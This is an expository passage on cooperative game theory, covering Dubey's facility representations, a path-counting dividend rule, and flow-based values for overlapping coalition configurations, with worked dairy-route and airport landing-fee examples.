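Dubey selects a rule by describing a game as a set of facilities, which makes one division seem obvious. Each facility has a fixed cost or income and a fixed set of users. A coalition that contains at least one user of a facility receives that facility's amount once, no matter how many of the users it contains. The facilities represent a game if the amounts each feasible coalition receives add up to its worth, and if the users of each facility form a feasible coalition. Since a facility's amount does not depend on which of its users are present, Dubey divides it equally among all of them. High-school students, actors and businessmen who knew no game theory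 proposed the same division when Dubey asked them.

When all coalitions can form, every game has essentially one such representation, and the division is the Shapley value. The method also works for the dairies with one tanker. With the worths of the line game, the representation is:

| Users | Amount | Share of each user |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Dairies 2 and 3 | 24 | 12 |
| All three dairies | −12 | −4 |

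Every coalition pays an overhead of 12. Dairy 1 alone makes 12 − 12 = 0, dairies 2 and 3 make 24 − 12 = 12, and all three make 24. Each dairy receives 8.

This is a flow rule with weight 1/3 on the chain through {1} and 2/3 on the chain through {2,3}. These weights would result if the dairies arrived in random order and the pair could start as soon as one of its members was present. Equal division of dividends reverses the weights and pays (4, 10, 10), which would result if the pair could start only once both members were present.

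Dividends also correspond to facilities, but to ones that produce value only when all their users are present. Dubey argues that such a facility depends on which users are present, so an equal split requires them to be interchangeable. Users often aren't interchangeable when some coalitions cannot form. This is a reason to prefer one set of facilities to another, although both sets are imagined and the dairies own neither.

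The method works for every game on a family, with only one possible division, exactly when a certain square matrix of zeros and ones is invertible. Its rows and columns stand for the non-empty feasible coalitions, and an entry is 1 if the two coalitions have a member in common. Dubey calls this condition full span. It holds whenever N is feasible and the complement of every other non-empty feasible coalition is feasible. It can also hold when N is not feasible. For example, suppose the only feasible coalitions are {a,b}, {b,c,d} and {d,e}, with costs of 18, 22 and 16. Facilities costing 6, 12 and 4 for these three sets of users represent the game, and players a to e pay 3, 7, 4, 6 and 2.

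The road does not have full span. In any representation, v(N) − v({1,2}) is the total for facilities that only dairy 3 uses. So is v({2,3}) − v({2}), because {1,3} is not feasible and therefore cannot be a set of users. In the line game these differences are 18 and 12, so no representation exists.

Even when the differences agree, the division may not be unique. Suppose dairies 1 and 3 are each worth 1 alone and every other non-empty coalition is worth 2. Facilities worth 1 each for {1,2} and {2,3} give the division (1/2, 1, 1/2). Facilities worth 1 each for {2} and N represent the same game but give (1/3, 4/3, 1/3).

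Dubey shows that the resulting rule is linear and has versions of the symmetry and null-player properties, but warns that these properties do not characterise it. The users of a single facility need not be interchangeable in the game it generates on a restricted family of coalitions, and players who do not use it need not be irrelevant. The argument for an equal split among users therefore depends on the facility interpretation.

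### Dividing dividends by counting paths

Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, give a uniqueness theorem that applies to the road, and the resulting rule pays the middle player. They remove ∅ from the coalition digraph and pay the coalitions that then have no incoming arcs, which they call roots. On the road, the roots are the three single dairies.

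Their weak-elements axiom requires that deleting a coalition whose dividend is 0 leave all payoffs unchanged, provided that each path through it is replaced by a direct arc. Two coalitions may then have several parallel arcs between them, which makes the digraph a multigraph. Once no intermediate coalitions remain, the flat-hierarchy axiom requires the roots to share a coalition's dividend in proportion to the number of arcs each has to it.

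These two axioms and linearity determine the rule. In the unanimity game of a coalition S, every coalition other than S and the roots has dividend 0 and can go. The remaining arcs from a root to S then correspond to the original paths, so each root's share of the dividend of S is

(number of paths from the root to S) / (number of paths from all roots to S).

Efficiency and symmetry follow. When all coalitions can form, every member of S has the same number of paths to S, and the rule is the Shapley value.

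On the road, one path leads to each pair from each of its members, so the members split the pair's dividend equally. Two paths lead to N from {2} and one each from {1} and {3}, so dairy 2 gets half of the dividend of N. The payoffs are (4.5, 12, 7.5), the same as under the position value. No value of t gives this result, because dairy 2 is null in the unanimity game of N when only joinings count. Forré and Jansma derive a weaker null-player condition, which gives a player 0 only if every feasible coalition containing that player has dividend 0, and N has a nonzero dividend.

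Forré and Jansma defend their rule with a three-player example in which {1,2} is the only feasible pair. Each player earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, and all three earn 7. Averaging over maximal chains, with equal splits for players who arrive together, gives (5/3, 5/3, 11/3). Forré and Jansma object that {1,2} adds nothing to what its members earn separately, so it should not affect the allocation, and without it the three players are alike. Their rule gives each player 7/3.

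The argument is appealing in that example, where each player has a single path to N. It is harder to accept in the road example because of the parallel arcs. Suppose {1,2} and {2,3} have dividend 0 and we delete them. Dairy 2 keeps two arcs to N and dairies 1 and 3 keep one each, so the dividend of N is still divided in the ratio 1:2:1. But if the two pairs had never been feasible, each dairy would have one arc and an equal share of the dividend. The dairies have the same opportunities in both cases, which differ only in the record of deleted coalitions.

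The rule also assigns amounts only to roots. For the dairies with one tanker, the root {2,3} receives 18 and dairy 1 receives 6, but the rule does not specify how dairies 2 and 3 should divide the 18.

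## Overlapping groups and product digraphs, 2024

The models so far record only whether a player is in the current coalition, but a player who belongs to several groups may have joined one of them and not yet another. A flight may carry passengers for two airlines, for example, and a town may run its water supply with some neighbours and its buses with others. In *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (2024), Algaba and colleagues record separately who has joined each group. Linearity, the null-player axiom and efficiency still lead to marginalist rules whose weights form a unit flow, but the flow now passes through lists that contain one coalition for each group. Many such flows exist, and further axioms narrow them down.

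### One coalition for each group

*Configuration values* (Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo, 2006) extended Owen's two-stage division to groups that may overlap. A coalition configuration is a list of groups P₁, …, Pₘ that together contain every player, and a partition is the special case without overlaps. Albizuri and colleagues let any coalition form. In *Cooperative Games and Coalition Cohesion Indices* (Fiestras Janeiro, Gallardo Morilla and colleagues, 2016), a coalition's feasibility depends on the cohesion of its members. Algaba and colleagues instead give each group its own family of feasible coalitions, which must contain ∅ and the whole group.

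Their main example has five players and two groups:

- P₁ = {1,2,3}, with feasible coalitions ∅, {1}, {2,3} and P₁;
- P₂ = {3,4,5}, with feasible coalitions ∅, {3,4} and P₂.

A coalition profile lists one feasible coalition for each group. In the profile ({2,3}, ∅), players 2 and 3 are working together in P₁ and nobody has joined P₂ yet. A game assigns a worth to each of the 4 · 3 = 12 profiles, with 0 for the empty profile (∅, ∅). What a coalition achieves in one group can therefore depend on which coalitions have formed in the others.

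The profiles are the vertices of the product digraph. Each arc enlarges the coalition in one group, along an arc of that group's own digraph, and leaves the coalitions in the other groups unchanged. The digraph of P₁ has four vertices and four arcs, and that of P₂ has three vertices and two arcs, so the product has 4 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 20 arcs.

We can picture player 3 as holding two seats, one in each group. A profile is then a coalition of seats, and the product digraph is the ordinary coalition digraph for six seats. But the rule assigns payoffs to players, not seats, and the null-player axiom also applies to players.

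Player 3 joins a group on ten of the twenty arcs, and he is null only if the worth stays the same on all ten. On some of these arcs he is already active in the other group, as on the arc from (∅, {3,4}) to ({2,3}, {3,4}). If the worth rises on that arc, player 3 is not null, even if the worth never changes when he joins his first group. Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to the worth of (P₁, P₂), the profile in which both groups are complete.

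This framework contains the earlier ones. If N is the only group, it is the model of Aguilera and colleagues. If each player forms a separate group, the profiles correspond to all subsets of N, as in Shapley's model.

### Joining twice in the general theorem

The theorems for one feasible family carry over to profiles, with the product digraph in place of the coalition digraph. The proof again treats each component of player i's arcs separately, but it needs one extra step. In a single family, every other coalition in the component of ∅ is one arc away from ∅. With overlapping groups this is no longer true. For player 3, the component of the empty profile is a square:

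(∅, ∅), ({2,3}, ∅), (∅, {3,4}) and ({2,3}, {3,4}).

The last profile is two arcs away from the empty one, because player 3 has joined twice. Algaba and colleagues therefore describe this component in general. It consists of the profiles in which each group has formed either nothing or a coalition that contains i and can form directly from ∅. Starting from the empty profile, one can reach any of these by filling in one group at a time, and player i joins at every step. The worth of the profile is then a sum of i's marginal contributions. In the example,

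v({2,3}, {3,4}) = [v({2,3}, {3,4}) − v({2,3}, ∅)] + [v({2,3}, ∅) − v(∅, ∅)].

Replacing each worth in the component by such a sum completes the proof.

There is also a shortcut that avoids describing the component. The worth of the empty profile is always 0, so its coefficient does not affect the payoffs. If that coefficient is chosen so that the coefficients in the whole component sum to zero, the spanning-tree argument used for the other components works here too.

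In the square, player 3 can join P₁ and then P₂, or P₂ and then P₁, and both routes produce the same total change in worth. Raising his weights by ε along one route and lowering them by ε along the other therefore leaves his payoff the same in every game. If players join one at a time, the payoffs determine all the weights in a single family, but not with overlapping groups, because a player in two groups can join them in either order.

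### Groups first, then members

Algaba and colleagues construct rules that divide the total in two steps, as Owen did. One flow rule divides it among the groups, which can arrive in any order. Each group then uses its own flow rule to divide its share among its members.

The worth of a feasible coalition K inside group q is the share that q receives in a game among the groups. In this game, K stands in for all of q, and every other group is either complete or absent. A player who belongs to several groups receives the sum of the payoffs from all of them.

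The result is again a flow rule, and its flow is a product. Suppose the coalition in group q grows from K to K′ while every other group is either complete or empty, and let S be the set of complete groups together with q. The flow on this arc is

Λ(K → K′, given S) = Λᴹ(S∖{q} → S) · Λ_q(K → K′),

where Λᴹ is the flow between groups and Λ_q is the flow within group q. The flow is zero on all other arcs. While group q is forming, the flow balances because Λ_q does, and at profiles where every group is complete or empty, it balances because Λᴹ does.

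Suppose all orders of the groups are equally likely, all maximal chains within a group are equally likely, and players who arrive together split their weight equally. With two groups, every arc of Λᴹ carries 1/2. The digraph of P₁ has two chains, one through {1} and one through {2,3}, so each of its arcs carries 1/2. The digraph of P₂ has only one chain, so its arcs carry 1.

| Growth within a group | Between groups | Within the group | Flow | Weights |
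|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁: ∅ to {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for player 1 |
| P₁: ∅ to {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 each for players 2 and 3 |
| P₁: {1} to P₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 each for players 2 and 3 |
| P₁: {2,3} to P₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for player 1 |
| P₂: ∅ to {3,4} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 each for players 3 and 4 |
| P₂: {3,4} to P₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 for player 5 |

Each row describes two arcs, one where the other group is empty and one where it is complete. For example, when P₂ is complete and player 1 joins {2,3} to complete P₁, the flow is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and all of it belongs to player 1.

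The product digraph has twelve maximal chains, but this flow uses only the four that complete one group before starting the other. Each of them has probability 1/4.

### Which flows are two-step flows

Two axioms characterize the flows with this product form. An arc is relevant if every group other than the growing one is empty or complete. In the example, twelve of the twenty arcs are relevant.

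The null flow axiom requires zero flow on every arc that is not relevant. Once a group starts to form, no other group can change until the first is complete.

Flow proportionality concerns two arcs within the same group q, from K to K′ and from L to L′. The ratio between the flows on them must not depend on which other groups are complete. To avoid dividing by zero, Algaba and colleagues state the condition as a product. For any two sets of groups S and S′ that both contain q,

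Λ(K → K′, given S) · Λ(L → L′, given S′) = Λ(K → K′, given S′) · Λ(L → L′, given S).

In the example, a unit flow on the product digraph has nine free parameters, and null flow reduces them to three. If the weights are non-negative, the three are the probabilities that P₁ forms before P₂, that P₁ starts with {1} if it forms first, and that P₁ starts with {1} if it forms second. Proportionality makes the last two probabilities equal, which leaves two parameters.

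The proof recovers both kinds of flow from the combined flow. For each profile in which some groups are complete and the rest are empty, it adds up the flow on the arcs where group q begins to form. Under null flow, all of that flow must stay within group q until the group is complete, so the same amount reaches the profile in which q is also complete. These totals form a unit flow between groups, which is Λᴹ.

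Group q must join eventually, so its totals over all possible sets of complete groups sum to 1, and at least one total is nonzero. Dividing the flow inside q at that set by its total gives a unit flow Λ_q. By proportionality, the flow inside q at every other set is Λ_q multiplied by the corresponding value of Λᴹ.

Null flow and proportionality are more natural for separate groups than for overlapping ones. After players 3 and 4 start P₂, player 3 might bring player 2 into P₁ before player 5 arrives, but null flow gives this step no weight. Once P₂ is complete, player 3 is already at work, which could make P₁ more likely to start with {2,3} than with {1}, but proportionality does not allow that.

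The axioms also apply to flows rather than payoffs, and different flows can give the same payoffs. Shifting player 3's weights around the square by ε leaves every payoff unchanged, but the arc from ({2,3}, ∅) to ({2,3}, {3,4}) then carries a flow of ε or −ε, which violates null flow. A rule can therefore satisfy the axioms under one choice of weights and violate them under another.

Algaba and colleagues then state that a flow rule is a two-step rule if and only if its flow satisfies both axioms. This needs a further condition when players arrive together, because the axioms constrain the total weight on an arc but not how it is divided among the players who join. Suppose player 3 receives the whole gain from forming {3,4} when P₁ is empty, and player 4 receives all of it when P₁ is complete. The flow can still be the one in the table, which satisfies both axioms. But the rule is not a two-step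 rule, because a two-step rule divides the gain from a given arc within a group in the same way whichever other groups are complete. Requiring equal splits solves the problem, which does not arise when players join one at a time.

### A unique rule when every coalition can form

If every subset of every group is feasible, two anonymity axioms can replace proportionality, and only one rule then satisfies all the axioms. They resemble the two symmetry axioms Owen used but apply to flows.

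- Intracoalitional anonymity: if the other groups stay the same, relabelling the members of a group does not change the flow on the arcs within it.
- Coalitional anonymity: relabelling the groups does not change the total flow with which a group begins to form when a given set of other groups is complete.

With null flow, these axioms lead to the Shapley weights both for groups and for members within a group, because the weights can depend only on how many groups or members are already present. A group that joins s − 1 others has flow (s−1)!(m−s)!/m!. Within a group of p members, a player who joins k others gets a share k!(p−k−1)!/p! of that flow.

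Write v(S,K) for the worth of the profile in which group q has formed K, the other groups in S are complete and the remaining groups are empty. The rule is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(s−1)!(m−s)!/m!] · [k!(p−k−1)!/p!] · [v(S, K∪{i}) − v(S, K)],

where the sum runs over every group q that contains i, every set S of groups that contains q, and every coalition K of other members of q.

Coalitional anonymity gives a group of ten the same weight as a group of one, so Harsanyi's objection to the Owen value applies here too. For games on ordinary coalitions, Albizuri and Vidal-Puga (2015), in *Values and coalition configurations*, allow unequal treatment by attaching a positive weight to each pair of a player and a group containing that player. Their rules generalise the weighted values of Levy and McLean, and their axioms include efficiency and linearity.

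### Credit for joining a second group

The configuration value of Albizuri and colleagues uses the same weights but starts from a game on ordinary coalitions. It replaces v(S,K) with the worth of the set of all players present, namely K and the members of the other groups in S. A player who belongs to one of those other groups is already in this set, so also joining group q does not change it and earns no credit. The rule on profiles can give credit for joining q in this case. The two rules agree whenever the worth of a profile depends only on which players are present.

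To illustrate the difference, suppose dairies 1 and 2 form one group and dairies 2 and 3 another, with a delivery round for each group. There are two ways to turn the line game into a game on profiles. In one, a dairy that has joined either round is available for both. In the other, a round earns nothing until both of its members have joined that round.

| Profile | Presence is enough | Each round needs both its members |
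|---|---|---|
| ({1,2}, ∅) | 6 | 6 |
| (∅, {2,3}) | 12 | 12 |
| ({1}, {2,3}) | 24 | 12 |
| ({1,2}, {3}) | 24 | 6 |
| ({1,2}, {2,3}) | 24 | 24 |

The two versions agree at all the other profiles that the rule uses. In both, the group {1,2} contributes 6 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so it receives 9. The group {2,3} contributes 12 or 18 and receives 15.

The members divide these amounts differently in the two versions. If presence is enough, dairy 1 can contribute to {1,2} without dairy 2 joining that group, as long as {2,3} is already complete. In {1,2}, dairy 1 alone is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · (24 − 12) = 6 and dairy 2 alone is worth 0, so the Shapley value gives 7.5 of the group's 9 to dairy 1 and 1.5 to dairy 2. In {2,3}, dairy 3 alone is worth 9, and the group's 15 splits into 3 for dairy 2 and 12 for dairy 3. The configuration value is therefore (7.5, 4.5, 12).

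If each round needs both its members, neither member is worth anything alone, so they split the group's amount equally, and the payoffs are (4.5, 12, 7.5). Dairy 2's payoff rises from 4.5 to 12 because it can join one round and still block the other.

Both allocations have appeared before. The configuration value here equals the uniform-chain rule, because the orders of arrival are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1, each with probability 1/4. None of these orders forms {1,3}, so the allocation does not depend on that coalition's worth, although Albizuri and colleagues' model assigns it one. The two rules differ for four dairies in a row with a group for each neighbouring pair, because the groups {1,2} and {3,4} can then form before {2,3}, and the coalition {1,2,4} arises if dairy 4 joins its group before dairy 3.

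The other allocation equals the position value, which also divides the total among the links and then splits each link's amount between its two ends. So the configuration value and the position value differ on the road only in whether dairy 2 has to join each round separately.

### From profiles back to coalitions

A rule for profiles can always produce payoffs for a game on ordinary coalitions if each profile is assigned the worth of the set of players present in it. The feasible coalitions are the sets of players present in at least one profile. An arc runs from one coalition to another if the product digraph has an arc from a profile with the first set of players to a profile with the second.

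The result is not always a flow rule on this new digraph, but Algaba and colleagues prove that it is one if every arc of the product digraph either leaves the set of players present unchanged or adds exactly the players who join on that arc. One can then add up the weights of all the profile arcs that lead from one coalition to the other.

The condition holds if the groups do not overlap, whatever their feasible families, because a joining player cannot already be present in another group. It also holds if every group has a regular family, where players join one at a time. Each step then either adds one new player to the set or, if that player is already present, leaves the set unchanged.

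The five-player example does not meet the condition. On the arc from ({2,3}, ∅) to ({2,3}, {3,4}), players 3 and 4 join P₂, but only player 4 is new. The same happens on the arc from (P₁, ∅) to (P₁, {3,4}), where the rule in the table of flows above gives player 3 weight 1/4.

This can violate the null-player axiom for ordinary coalitions. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1 to 4 and 0 otherwise. In the digraph of ordinary coalitions, player 3 joins only ∅ and {1}, always with one other player, so he never completes the four and is null. But he receives 1/4 when player 4's arrival completes the four after P₁ has formed. He receives another 1/8 on the arc from ({1}, P₂) to (P₁, P₂), where player 2's arrival raises the worth. His total is 3/8, all for increases in worth that occur when he is already present.

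The new digraph can also differ from the usual coalition digraph. In another of the paper's examples, one group has the feasible coalitions ∅, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3,4}, and the other has ∅ and {1,5}. If {1,5} forms first, the next step can lead to {1,2,3,5}, skipping the feasible coalition {1,2,5}.

Some arcs of the usual digraph may be missing even when all the families are regular, although Algaba and colleagues say that the two digraphs coincide in that case. Suppose one group can form only in the orders 2-1-4-3 and 3-1-4-2, and player 2 is also the only member of another group. Both {1,2} and {1,2,3} are feasible. But {1,2} arises only when the first group has formed {1,2}, and {1,2,3} arises only when it has formed {1,3}, so no single step connects them. This does not affect the theorem, because every arc that comes from the profiles adds one player and therefore belongs to the usual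 digraph, and the flow is zero on the missing arcs.

### Shared flights and landing fees

In the 2025 journal version, Algaba and colleagues name airport landing fees as an application. Under a code-sharing agreement, several airlines sell seats on the same flight, so the flight belongs to more than one group. In *A contemporary approach on revisited cost allocation using airport games*, Saavedra-Nieves and Fiestras-Janeiro (2025) propose using the configuration value to set landing fees. They give a new characterisation of the value and an exact formula for it in airport games, and apply the formula to a Spanish airport.

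In an airport game, the cost of a set of flights is the cost of the most expensive runway that any of them needs. Suppose flights 1, 2 and 3 need runways that cost 6, 12 and 18. Airline A operates flight 1, airline B operates flight 3, and flight 2 may belong to either airline or to both.

| Groups | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Flight 2 belongs to A | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
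| Flight 2 belongs to B | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Flight 2 belongs to both | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

Sharing raises the fee for flight 2 from 4.5 to 7.5, although the flight needs the same runway as before. Under the configuration value, a shared flight arrives with the first of its airlines, so it tends to arrive early, when more of the runway is still unpaid for. The same tendency lowered dairy 2's payoff in the line game, because later arrivals brought larger gains.
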